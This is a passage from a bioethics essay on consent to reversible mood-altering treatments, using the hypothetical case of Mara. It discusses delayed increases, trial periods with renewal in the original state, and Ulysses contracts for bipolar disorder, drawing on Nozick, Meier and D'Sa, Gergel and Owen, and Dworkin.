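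A waiting period avoids these difficulties because Mara would decide in her old mood. It could also give her time to recover from a bad moment, since she might accept the offer at four in the morning after a sleepless night and think differently by the weekend. In a fortnight she could talk to her sister, read about other users' lives and write down what she would be sorry to lose. The seller should then ask her again before starting the intervention, so that it doesn't go ahead just because she forgot to cancel.

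While she waits, she may discover that she accepted under pressure or misunderstood the offer. But she would have to try the setting to learn whether she would neglect her sister.

### Quick to turn down, slow to turn up

Online gambling offers an example of *asymmetric timing*, in which a change towards less risk takes effect at once and a change towards more risk takes effect only after a delay. In Britain, customers can set a limit on how much they deposit. The operator must apply a request to lower the limit as soon as it can, but a customer who asks to raise it has to wait at least 24 hours and then confirm that he still wants to. In Germany, the wait is seven days.

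The delay works if the urge to bet fades before it ends. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether the gambler is thinking clearly, because the operator only has to know whether he is asking for a higher limit or a lower one. Nor does it overrule him for long, since he gets the higher limit if he still wants it the next day. (Self-exclusion, which keeps a gambler out even after he has changed his mind, is a much stronger measure.)

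Asymmetric timing is the design in this section that transfers best to changes of mood. The Parkinson's clinic already uses a version of it, letting patients lower their stimulation freely but raise it only slightly each day. Under the same pattern, Mara could lower her setting or switch it off at any time, but she would have to wait two weeks and confirm before each increase. With four equal steps, she would need at least eight weeks to reach full strength.

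She would make the first of those four decisions in her old mood. She would make the other three with the setting already affecting her, though less strongly than after the increase she was considering. Her later confirmations would therefore be weaker evidence than the first, but better than a single confirmation at full strength. With a gradual increase, she could also stop at a level that eased her worry but still let her miss her sister.

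The delay could help even more if she ever switched the setting off, even from a moment's doubt or curiosity. Her old mood would return the same day, and she would have two weeks to look at her life with her old concerns before she could restart the setting. Without the delay, she might restart it after the first bad night and learn very little.

However, asymmetric timing can't create that moment of doubt. A gambler's urge may pass overnight, but Mara's contentment lasts as long as the setting is on, so no delay can outlast it. The rule may also discourage her from turning the setting off. If she could restart it immediately, she might turn it off for an afternoon to see what that was like, but if she had to spend two weeks worrying before she could restart, she would have a good reason never to try. Gamblers face a similar temptation to set a high limit at the start, knowing that they can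 always lower it.

The rule also depends on knowing which direction is dangerous. A higher deposit limit always exposes a gambler to larger losses, but a patient with severe depression may be in most danger with her treatment off. A compulsory two-week wait before restarting could have been fatal for the patients who relapsed in Holtzheimer's trial. For patients like these, the delay should apply only to increases above the level that relieved the illness, so that they can return to that level at once.

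## Trial periods and consent renewed in the original state

Easy cancellation and delayed increases both leave Mara's setting on until she asks for it to stop. A different rule would switch it off on a fixed date and turn it back on only if she agreed once she was back in her old mood. The setting would then stop even if she had no motive to undo it.

### Nozick's two-year clause

Nozick's (1974) thought experiment *The Experience Machine* includes a break of this kind. The machine can give people any experiences they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They float in a tank with electrodes on their brains and believe that everything is really happening. They choose two years of experiences from a large library, and when those end, they spend "ten minutes or ten hours" outside the tank choosing the next two.

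Nozick was arguing that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, and he expected his readers to refuse the experience machine. He added the library and the breaks for readers who worried about missing desirable experiences, not as a safeguard. The break's one great merit as a safeguard is that the user comes out whether or not he wants to. But he comes out to choose his next experiences, and nobody asks him whether he wants to go back in. Ten minutes would also be too short for him to learn how his life outside, including his marriage, had changed.

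When Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989, he asked about plugging in for life. He treated temporary use as a different question, and allowed that a visit might teach people something or change them in ways that helped their actual lives. He also thought that a person on the machine would not choose anything freely. If so, a user would make free choices only during the breaks.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Weijers (2014) found that 84 per cent of participants would not plug into the 1974 version of the machine. Of those who refused, 9 per cent gave reasons such as the depressing prospect of getting out every two years. People who prefer the on-state find a scheduled return to baseline unpleasant, and those who expect this may try to avoid returning.

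De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already connected to the machine, and only 13 per cent chose to leave for reality. His sample was small, but the result fits status quo bias. Someone taking a break after two years in the machine is in much the same position as De Brigard's participants. He remembers where he has been, but he still isn't choosing as someone who has never used the machine.

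Mara's setting is less drastic than the tank because it doesn't deceive her about the world. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, and the share who favoured pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Many people who would refuse the tank might therefore accept Mara's offer, particularly if they could try it first.

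### Sampling a transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it is radically new to a person and fundamentally changes her. She can't know beforehand what it will be like. Pugh points out that this makes consent difficult, because if an autonomous decision requires a substantial understanding of the options, it is unclear whether anyone can autonomously choose a transformative treatment.

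He thinks reversible treatment offers a way around the problem. Unlike surgery that destroys the tissue, deep brain stimulation lets a patient learn something of what the changed state is like without committing to it permanently.

A trial of this kind deals with the patient's ignorance, but the change in her remains a problem. If Mara tries her setting for three months and then decides with it still on, she will know what it is like but may no longer care about what she has lost. She needs to decide after the setting is turned off, when she can remember the experience and has her old concerns back.

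A short trial can also miss slow effects. Pugh describes the *burden of normality*, the difficulty that some people have after a treatment frees them from a long illness. It can affect their emotions, values and relationships in new ways. Nobody would discover this in a weekend, nor would Mara discover the distance from her sister. But going back may become harder the longer a trial lasts.

### The Dutch patient who chose the psychiatric ward

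One patient did make such a decision with his device off. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted his electrodes, stimulation was making him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug did not help, and his doctors judged him mentally incompetent.

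When doctors adjusted the stimulation, the patient's mood, insight and judgement returned to normal, but his movement symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting both controlled these symptoms and kept his mood and judgement normal. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the range of settings that could do both had narrowed as his disease progressed.

The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, lucid but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent to decide when he was not receiving stimulation, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

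Pugh uses the case to support reversible trials, because the man had experienced both states before he chose. His decision is also better evidence of endorsement than anything the Brisbane man said while his stimulation was on, because stimulation wasn't producing the decision. People in their original state don't always choose cautiously, since this man chose to give up his competence.

However, he was choosing between two bad states. Like Hume's passenger, who would drown if he left the ship, he had a strong reason to stay whether or not he liked where he was. His choice shows that he preferred mania to being bedridden, but not that he approved of being manic. It would also be hard to ask him again, because his doctors would have to make him bedridden for each review, and he would probably find the off-state worse every time as his disease progressed.

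### Meier and D'Sa's five strategies

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose making this kind of questioning a regular part of consent for patients with brain stimulators. They distinguish two ways stimulation can affect a decision. It can determine whether a patient has decision-making capacity at all, as it did for the Dutch man, or it can change what a patient chooses even though they have capacity with the device on and with it off.

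If a patient lacks capacity in one device state, the paper recommends trying the other. The Mental Capacity Act requires all practicable steps to help people decide for themselves, and switching the device on or off is often practicable. If a patient has capacity, the paper recommends offering to ask her in both states.

Their invented patient, Ruth, has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease that steadies her movements but lowers her mood. She learns that she has bowel cancer. One operation would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, while a harder one would try to remove it. With her device on, she thinks the harder operation is too risky and the recovery more than she could bear, but with the device off, she feels able to manage it. She understands and weighs the facts in both states.

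When the two answers agree, the doctors need do no more. When they differ, Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to proceed.

The doctors could follow the answer Ruth gives in her *usual device state*, because she will probably live with the result in that state. But her settings may change, and her preferences may change with them. They could follow her *latest decision*, as clinics generally do now. She will have had the most time and information by then, but if doctors have been altering her settings for tests, she may give that answer in a state she has hardly lived in. Following her *earliest decision* would give her the least time to learn about her options, and the state she was in when she first saw the surgeons is arbitrary. It would also require changing the law, because an earlier decision can't bind a patient who still has capacity.

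The fourth strategy is *confrontation*. The doctors record Ruth's decision and her reasons word for word, change the device state and wait for the change to take effect. They then ask her to decide again and give her reasons, under otherwise identical conditions. After she has done so, they show her what she said the first time and ask whether she wants to change her mind. Meier and D'Sa expect this to give the most detailed picture, but it would take a lot of clinicians' time. Patients also often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two blend into one coherent story.

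To treat both states fairly, the doctors would then have to return the device to its first state and let Ruth consider her second set of reasons from there. Meier and D'Sa concede that if she still gave different answers, she would have "no neutral first-personal viewpoint" from which to settle the matter, since her device is always either on or off. Someone else could judge which choice fits her life as a whole, but few clinicians know a patient well enough to notice subtle changes. A relative might, but consulting one would require Ruth's consent and could add new influences.

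The last strategy is *redesign*, in which the doctors change the treatments on offer until Ruth chooses the same one in both states. This isn't always medically possible, and if they narrow the options too far, she has nothing to choose between.

Meier and D'Sa do not say which strategy is best, because they think that would require choosing a theory of the authentic self. They think it is more urgent for clinics to start checking for disagreement.

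### When the question is the setting itself

Meier and D'Sa discuss consent to other treatments, such as Ruth's operation. Using their method to decide whether the stimulation itself should continue extends it. They also warn that the method is less suitable when the stimulator treats a psychiatric disorder, because switching it off could cause extreme distress or endanger the patient or others.

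The extension raises a new difficulty. Ruth's cancer is the same whether her device is on or off, and she has to live with the operation in either state. But if we ask Mara whether to keep her setting, we are asking her in each state whether that state should continue. Suppose she says yes with the setting on and no with it off.

| Strategy | Which answer would prevail | Difficulty in Mara's case |
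|---|---|---|
| Usual device state | Yes | The longer the setting has run, the stronger its claim to be her usual state |
| Latest decision | The answer from the second interview | Whoever arranges the order of the interviews decides the outcome |
| Earliest decision | Yes, her original acceptance | She gave it before she could know about her sister |
| Confrontation | Neither, if she holds to both | She reads each set of reasons in the opposite mood |
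| Redesign | A weaker setting, if she accepts it in both states | With the setting on, she may accept it only because little troubles her |

Redesign is the most attractive strategy if a weaker setting would ease Mara's worry and still let her miss her sister. If no such setting exists, we have to choose between her answers, but we can do so without deciding which Mara is the real one. With the setting on, she would say yes however the year had gone, which is a reason to prefer the answer she gives with it off, since that answer can depend on what happened.

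The Bayesian calculation used earlier for the unused switch also applies here. Suppose there is an even chance that the setting has suited her by her original standards. Suppose also that, in her old mood, she would renew it 98 per cent of the time if it had suited her and 10 per cent of the time if it had not. If she renews in that mood, the probability that it suited her rises from 0.5 to 0.91. If she renews with the setting on, her renewal is as weak a piece of evidence as her unused switch was, and the probability stays at about 0.50.

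This reasoning sometimes favours the on-state. A man with severe depression might refuse every treatment when he is ill, even one that had given him two good years, because he can't imagine anything helping. His answers in the on-state would then be more informative, as long as he could still complain when things went badly.

### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment that returned people to something like their baseline for a month. It compared Facebook users who deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections with users who did not.

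Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their subjective well-being rose. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarised. When the experiment ended and they were free to go back, they used Facebook much less than before, and the reduction persisted. They also valued it less, as measured by the payment they asked for to stay off it.

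Economists often estimate what a free service is worth by asking how much they would have to pay people to give it up. Allcott and colleagues suggest that such figures may be too high, because people named a lower price after going without the service. Some current users had evidently overestimated how much they would miss it. Researchers could not have learned this from an unused account or from a survey of people who were still logged in.

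The experiment gives qualified support to scheduled breaks. People may have learned from a month away that they were better off without Facebook, or the month may simply have weakened a habit. If so, the break changed what they wanted instead of revealing what they already wanted. The results also mix gains with losses, and someone who cares about following the news could reasonably conclude that the month left them worse off. Everyone who took part must also have been willing to give up Facebook for a month, and the people most attached to it might have refused.

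Facebook users can also still feel annoyed, bored or lonely while using it. If even they learned something from a month's break, Mara might learn more from one, because she will have had fewer complaints to learn from beforehand.

### A renewal protocol for Mara

A protocol for renewing Mara's consent has to specify how long the setting runs, how long it stays off, what someone asks her and what happens if she doesn't answer.

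1. Before she first uses the setting, Mara writes down what she hopes it will do, what she would be sorry to lose and how she could tell. She also answers some questions about what matters to her, and an independent person keeps a copy.
2. The setting runs for three months and then switches itself off. If she renews it, later periods last a year.
3. In the last week of each period, with the setting still on, she records whether she wants to continue and why.
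4. The setting stays off for four weeks. The first two are a washout period, and nothing she decides in them counts.
5. In the fourth week, she compares the period with what she wrote at the start, answers the original questions again and says whether she wants to renew. She then reads the reasons she recorded with the setting on and may revise her answer.
6. If she renews, the setting restarts at the same strength or a lower one. If she refuses or does not answer, it stays off.

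The review should begin with facts that she can check. How often did she see her sister, and who suggested it? What went wrong during the year, and what did she do about it? She should answer these questions before considering what she misses about the setting and whether a weaker one would supply it. Finally, to guard against status quo bias, she should ask whether she would accept the setting if she had never used it and someone offered it today with an accurate account of the past year.

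The first period is short because going back is likely to be easiest early on. It may be too short to reveal slow harms, so the reviews continue after the first trial. Four weeks off gives her time for some sleepless nights and some recovery from them, and the Facebook users learned something from a break of that length.

Mara's setting needs almost no washout, but washout times for real interventions vary. Meier and D'Sa report that the effects of deep brain stimulation can take up to a few hours to fade, while psychoactive drugs have half-lives of a few hours to several weeks. They think asking in both states is practical for short-acting drugs such as methylphenidate, but not for electroconvulsive therapy, whose effects last longer after treatment stops.

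Unlike a subscription that renews automatically, the setting lapses unless Mara renews it. If she forgets the review, she has to ask for the setting back, and she will be well able to do that in a mood where things bother her. The same default could be dangerous for a patient with severe depression, who might be too ill to answer. Even the scheduled break could be dangerous, as it was in Holtzheimer's trial. For such patients, a review might involve only a small reduction in the setting, or there might have to be no break at all.

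We can estimate what a review is worth by returning to the two-year example, in which waiting a year to learn from other users was worth 6. Suppose there is one review, in the first four weeks of the second year. Let *q* be the probability that Mara, in her old mood, declines to renew a setting that has turned out badly, and assume that she always renews a good one. Then

value of starting now = 1.2 + (48/52) × (1.2 + 4.8*q*)

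The 1.2 is the expected value of the first year, and the fraction allows for the four weeks without the setting. If *q* is 0.9, starting now is worth about 6.3, slightly more than waiting. With only a switch and a one-in-ten chance that she would use it, starting now was worth 2.88. The review more than doubles the value of the offer because stopping no longer depends on a motive that the setting removes. But starting now is better than waiting only if the review is good enough for *q* to exceed about 0.83.

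### Where the protocol breaks down

The protocol assumes that when the setting is off, Mara judges it roughly as she would have before she first used it, but this could be false for several reasons.

If stopping causes withdrawal, Mara may renew because she feels terrible rather than because the setting has been good for her. A longer washout helps when the symptoms pass within weeks. But some patients who stopped dopamine agonists took more than a year to recover, so a proper washout would have lasted longer than the period under review. Suppose withdrawal led Mara to renew 70 per cent of bad settings instead of 10 per cent. A renewal would then raise the probability that the setting had suited her only from 0.5 to 0.58. Because she would still have consented in the off-state and after a delay, her consent would look as genuine as before, but it would be much weaker evidence that the setting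 had suited her.

Mara will also remember the on-state. Meier and D'Sa note that these memories will probably influence a patient's second decision, though their emotional tone may differ once the device state has changed. An ordinary bad night may seem worse to her after a year without one.

Erasing the memory of the trial would not help. In Nozick's later version of the machine, users forget that they plugged in, so that nothing spoils the illusion. If Mara forgot her year with the setting, she could judge it without nostalgia, but only from other people's reports. The trial was supposed to give her knowledge she could not get any other way, and she can't keep that knowledge without being affected by it.

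Mara's baseline will drift too. By the fifth review, her sister may have stopped ringing. If Mara compares each year only with the last, every step may seem acceptable even though she would have refused the whole change at the start. Her original list gives her a fixed comparison. But people's priorities also change for good reasons, and at 45 she may rightly disagree with what she wrote at 40. She can see from the list that she has changed, but not how much of the change came from the setting.

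The hardest effects to detect are those that outlast the washout, as the Brisbane man's mania did after his doctors turned off the current. Meier and D'Sa think effects that are fully reversible at first could conceivably become permanent after long stimulation. They recommend warning patients if time under stimulation threatens their ability to return to the earlier state and compare the two.

Partial recovery would be especially misleading. Suppose that when Mara's setting is turned off, her worry returns within a day but her indifference to her sister remains. She sleeps badly, frets about money and sounds like her old self, so everyone trusts her answer. But her concern for her sister, the one concern that would have led her to refuse, is still missing. Her answers to the original questions might reveal this if she once put her sister near the top and now doesn't mention her. Both Mara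 and a reviewer who doesn't know her could easily miss it.

Each of these problems is likely to be smaller after three months than after five years, so the first review is probably the most trustworthy. But it is also based on the least evidence, because the slow harms will hardly have begun.

The protocol works only if the setting is switched off. On the last day of a contented year, Mara may ask to skip the review. She has decision-making capacity, she remembers agreeing to the break, and she now thinks it would be a pointless month of misery. Meier and D'Sa say that clinicians may inform such a patient and recommend a change of settings, but may not insist on one. If Mara can cancel the break, the protocol again depends on what she wants while the setting is on. Otherwise, someone will have to switch it off against her present wishes because she once asked them to.

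## Instructions given in advance to overrule one's later wishes

Before she starts, Mara could sign a *Ulysses contract*, an instruction telling someone to switch the setting off on the agreed date even if she objects. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The song changes his wishes, but the crew are unaffected because they have wax in their ears.

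Psychiatrists call such an instruction a *self-binding directive*. It is meant mainly for people with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of mania and of depression and are often well in between. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode, people emptied his flat, including the bed, and took his car. His family can tell when an episode is starting, but at that stage P resists treatment and seems in control, so doctors usually conclude that they can't yet treat him by force. By the time they can, he has already come to harm. When he is well, he asks doctors to detain him as soon as the next episode begins, although he hates being detained.

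An ordinary *psychiatric advance directive* records which treatments a person would accept or refuse in a crisis, and she can write it alone. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* that someone who signs a self-binding directive also consents in advance to admission or treatment against her will, and can't revoke that consent in the circumstances the directive covers. A member of her treatment team signs it too. Supporters of ordinary directives often hope to reduce compulsory treatment, whereas someone signing a self-binding directive is asking for it to start sooner.

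### A directive for mania, step by step

Gergel and Owen propose a procedure that would work roughly as follows for P.

1. While P is well, a clinician checks that he has decision-making capacity and that nobody is pressuring him. They agree on a treatment, based on what happened in earlier episodes.
2. P lists the behaviour that usually precedes an episode. His signs include fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. He can specify how many must appear.
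3. When his clinical team sees these signs, they offer him the treatment. If he refuses, professionals assess his capacity at once, using what he wrote about himself as evidence.
4. If they find that he lacks capacity, they detain and treat him as he asked, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A tribunal or court oversees the detention in the usual way.
5. P can describe how long treatment should take and what would show that he has recovered. Clinicians and the tribunal take this into account but don't have to follow it.
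6. P can change or cancel the directive whenever he has capacity, and only then.

The signs trigger an assessment, and P goes to hospital against his will only if it finds that he lacks capacity. The procedure therefore depends on mania usually removing capacity, and the evidence for this is good. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. People often regain capacity in about a month, and assessors who follow a structured method usually agree.

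### Dutch and English law

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding since 2008, but Gergel and Owen report that its safeguards were so complicated that very few people used it. A new act replaced it in 2020. According to the act's text on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, a person aged 16 or over can draw up a *self-binding declaration* with the clinician responsible for her care. They describe the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care, what that care may include, its maximum length, when it should end and how long the declaration is valid. An independent doctor or other approved expert states whether she can reasonably judge her own interests. She, the clinician and the hospital's medical director then sign the declaration.

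She can revoke the declaration only through the same procedure, so she can't simply tear it up once she is manic. But the declaration isn't a legal ground for compulsory care. Clinicians still need a court authorisation or an emergency measure, and her behaviour must be leading to serious harm that no voluntary or milder care could prevent. The public prosecutor and the psychiatrist who reports on her condition receive the declaration as evidence. A draft amendment on internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site, would create a court authorisation based on the declaration and let clinicians begin care while the court decides. They would still have to show that the general criteria for compulsory care applied.

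England and Wales have chosen a weaker instrument, the *advance choice document*. The *Mental Health Act 2025*, under *Help and information for patients*, defines it as a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about future psychiatric admission or treatment. The person must have capacity when she makes it, and it applies only to matters on which she later lacks capacity. Health authorities must arrange information and help for people who might want one. Rethink Mental Illness, in its publication *The Mental Health Act 2025*, expects the Act's main terms to take effect in 2027 at the earliest.

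The Act gives more force to refusals than to requests. If a detained patient lacks capacity but has validly refused a medicine in advance, clinicians can normally give it only for a compelling reason and with a second doctor's certificate. The reason is compelling if no suitable alternative is available, or if the patient has also refused or ruled out every alternative. The Act makes exceptions for urgent treatment.

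A request for early detention has no such protection. Clinicians must consider it, and NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, expects that they will have to give a reason if they don't follow an advance choice document. But they can detain P only if he meets the legal criteria at the time. *The Mental Health Act 2025*, a summary by the law firm Hempsons, notes that the criteria will require a risk of "serious harm", whereas the present test is whether detention is necessary for someone's health or safety. The change should protect people from needless detention, but it could make it harder for P to get the early admission he wants.

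### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 people with the disorder who completed the survey, 77 per cent thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. The researchers analysed written reasons from 565 people, 463 (82 per cent) of them in favour. Of these supporters, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk.

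The 82 per cent somewhat overstates support, because people who were unsure were much less likely to explain their answer. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and people who care about advance planning may have been more likely to reply. The question was also milder than P's request, as it didn't mention detention or forced medication. Respondents first read that some people consider a self-binding statement a good idea, then answered a question about respecting an advance care plan that a person no longer agrees with. However, about a third of those who gave reasons had been detained at least once, and supporters were more likely to have been detained than opponents (36 per cent against 25 per cent), so many knew what compulsory treatment involves.

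Opponents often rejected the idea that illness had invalidated their judgement. One wrote that mania made them happy and productive, and that they did far more damage when depressed. They expected a psychiatrist to press them to treat both. They had already experienced mania and valued it when well, so a rule that always gave priority to the calmer state would be unfair to them.

### The first case report

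*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman it calls Jessica, who is in her fifties and has lived with bipolar disorder for decades. English law doesn't provide for self-binding, so her advance document combined a request for compulsory admission with her own account of how she behaves when she lacks capacity. She began drafting it during a low period, and the team postponed the work until she recovered.

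When she later became manic, she accepted the document at first and then rejected it, arguing that she had been depressed when she wrote it. This was partly true, but the document included an update she had written after recovering and a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity at the time, so the clinicians could answer her objection, and they detained her. Almost a year later, when she was well, she said they should follow what she had written and overrule what she said when manic.

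Stephenson and colleagues relate this to the "thank you" theory, which holds that forced treatment can be justified if the patient needed it, lost and then regained capacity, and afterwards approves. Later approval alone would be weak evidence, because the treatment might have produced it. Jessica held the same view before her treatment, so the treatment can't have created it. Her approval is therefore much closer to endorsement than Mara's contentment is.

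The document didn't work reliably. At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica during the crisis, but only two used it to plan her treatment, and both worked in teams connected with the research project. The researchers chose her case partly because she wanted to publish her story. Her case shows that self-binding can work as intended, but not how often it would.

In 2023, Stephenson and colleagues reviewed 50 articles on self-binding. The most common dispute was whether it increases autonomy, by letting people live according to their own plans, or reduces it, by preventing them from acting on their wishes at the time. Other writers hoped it would prevent harm and improve relationships, or feared that clinicians would misjudge capacity. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages*, the researchers concluded that the benefits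 clearly outweigh the risks. That is a reasonable judgement about the arguments, but most of the articles contained no new data, so the review can't establish how patients would fare.

### Trials of ordinary advance directives

Randomised trials have tested related documents. Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) worked with 394 people in France who had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related illness and had recently had a compulsory admission. Half were offered help from a *peer worker*, someone who had experienced mental illness, to write an advance directive. Over the next year, 27 per cent of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Contact with the peer worker, as well as the directive, may have contributed to the difference. An English trial of joint crisis plans with 569 people, led by Graham Thornicroft (2013), found no significant effect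 on compulsory admissions. Gergel and Owen note that many of its clinical teams set aside no time for the plans.

Neither trial tested self-binding, and their main measure, compulsory admissions, would suit it badly. If P's directive worked as he wished, doctors might detain him more often but earlier, and perhaps for less time, which would count as a failure by that measure. A better trial would compare how much money people lost, how long they spent in hospital and what they thought of it all once they had recovered.

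### Gamblers who exclude themselves

Self-binding is much more common in gambling. In Britain, someone can use the free service GAMSTOP to bar himself from every licensed gambling website for six months, a year or five years. If he changes his mind after a week, he can't cancel, however calmly he argues. The bar stays in place after the period ends until he asks for its removal, and he must then wait another 24 hours.

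Nobody assesses the gambler's capacity at any stage. He has to wait even if he is able to weigh the decision, which Gergel and Owen would not allow for psychiatric treatment. The difference is easier to accept because the company only declines to take his bets, whereas doctors who enforce P's directive may lock P in a ward and inject him.

A self-imposed ban keeps people out only if someone enforces it. Missouri used to let gamblers ban themselves from its casinos for life. Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 of them four to ten years later and found that half of those who had tried to get back in had succeeded. Most of the people interviewed had still reduced their gambling, so the decision to enrol may have helped more than the ban. The state later allowed people to apply to have the ban lifted after five years.

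Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to close his telephone account and exclude him. The company failed to do so properly, and he then lost about £2 million. In 2008 an English judge held that the company had breached a duty to him but awarded no damages for the losses, because he would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway.

### Objections to self-binding

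Disability-rights critics object to the forced treatment itself. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects assessments of mental capacity and wants involuntary treatment abolished, though it also supports the right to plan in advance. These positions conflict in P's case, because he has planned his own involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues reply that many people with bipolar disorder recognise that their judgement fails and want others to act when it does. Critics who refuse to let them arrange this override a considered choice in the name of autonomy.

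That is a strong reply for people like P, if the choice is really theirs. One opponent in the survey described a controlling family and feared a permanent commitment. The Bochum researchers recommend having a neutral person present at the drafting, which would help with open pressure. It would do less for a patient who agrees because she depends on her relatives and doesn't want to disappoint them.

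Another objection is that others may enforce the directive while the person still has capacity. Capacity usually fades gradually, so someone in the early stages of mania may be spending his savings while still able to make a valid decision. The philosopher J. K. Davis has argued that such a person's directive could bind him even then, because the wishes he has when well dominate his life over time. Gergel and Owen disagree, insisting that anyone with capacity must be free to revoke the directive, even though clinicians may then have to wait while the person does some harm.

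They hope to shorten the wait by using the directive in the capacity assessment. This is sensible, since a stranger wouldn't know that P doesn't normally quote the Bible. But assessors could treat the signs he listed as proof of incapacity, which would bind him to the list even if he could still decide for himself. To avoid this, assessors would have to show separately that he can't understand or weigh the decision in front of him.

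The signs that trigger a directive can also be misleading. In a Dutch case under the old law, a woman's directive authorised up to six weeks of compulsory care if two of eight signs appeared. These included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, all of which she might also do in December when she was well.

Suppose P's warning signs appear in 90 per cent of the weeks when an episode is starting and in 2 per cent of other weeks, and that an episode starts in one week out of 100. Over 10,000 weeks, the signs would appear in 90 weeks when an episode was starting and 198 when it wasn't, so fewer than a third of the alarms would be correct. If assessors then judged 95 per cent of each group correctly, about nine in ten of their decisions to detain would be right. Assessment would make the directive far safer, but P would still sometimes be wrongly detained.

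### Margo, who was happy with dementia

Gergel and Owen base their proposal partly on *precedent autonomy*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that the wishes a person had when she was autonomous take priority over those she has after losing autonomy. Dworkin's best-known example is closer to Mara's situation than mania is, because the person in it is happy.

Margo was a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student visited regularly. She enjoyed her sandwiches, kept painting much the same picture, and read mysteries without following the plot. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has an infection that antibiotics would cure. The question is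 whether her doctors should let her die.

Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a person's life as a whole goes well by her own standards. He argued that if Margo once thought a long, childlike old age would spoil the life she had made, she still has an interest in avoiding it, even though she can no longer think about it. He also held that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Since Margo has lost that ability, her doctors respect her autonomy by following her earlier decision. He allowed that they might have other reasons for treating her, such as compassion, but said that doing so would violate her autonomy.

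The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people plan their lives as works with a fitting end, and pointed out that a healthy person may know little about living with dementia. Margo might have signed because she expected to be frightened and miserable, and she can't revise the document now that she is neither. Dresser also questioned whether the earlier person's choices must bind someone so changed. She thought that doctors and the law should protect the patient in front of them, who is enjoying her life and would lose it if they followed the document.

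Dresser is more persuasive about what the doctors should do, because withholding the antibiotics would kill a happy woman based on a prediction she may have got wrong. But Dworkin's distinction between experiential and critical interests explains what might be wrong in Mara's case. Her experiential interests are very well met. If being close to her sister was part of what she thought made her life good, the setting may have damaged a critical interest, and her good mood doesn't show otherwise.

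On Dworkin's account, however, Mara's earlier instruction has no authority over her because she is competent. He imagined a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions in advance and then pleads for one while deranged. Dworkin thought doctors should follow the refusal, but give him the blood if he were still competent and had simply changed his mind.

The stakes are lower for Mara than for Margo, which strengthens the case for enforcing Mara's instruction. Nobody can correct the mistake if doctors wrongly let Margo die, whereas if someone wrongly makes Mara take her four-week break, she has a bad month and can then restart the setting. Dresser's objection about ignorance is also weaker here, because the break is meant to let Mara decide again with more knowledge.

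### Why the model suits Mara badly

P's directive has authority partly because he has been manic many times. He knows what he does when manic, how it harms him and how it feels when doctors intervene. Mara has never been in the state she wants to guard against. She could partly make up for this by signing only a short instruction before her three-month trial and writing a longer one during the break that follows, after experiencing both states. But the longer instruction would rest on one short, good experience.

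P also has recognisable symptoms. Mara's contentment can't serve as a trigger, but she could choose an outside fact, such as seeing her sister fewer than four times in six months. However, she might see her sister less because her sister had moved to Canada, or because of a quarrel that would have happened anyway. A fixed date, such as the first of June, avoids these mistakes because nobody has to decide that Mara is unwell. It also gives the person holding the switch no evidence that anything has gone wrong, so he would have to make her miserable while she was cheerful, with only the date as a reason.

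If she objected, she would very probably still have capacity, so an English advance choice document would have no effect on the decision. Under Gergel and Owen's procedure, she could revoke her directive that morning. A rule that let her directive override her objection would also bind people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

Mara's later gratitude also cannot show whether the person with the switch decided correctly. People such as Jessica can look back on what others did once their mania ends, but Mara's contentment continues until somebody stops it. If the person with the switch enforces the break, the worried Mara may thank him, and if he gives way, the contented Mara will certainly thank him. Each would be grateful for the decision that left her as she is.

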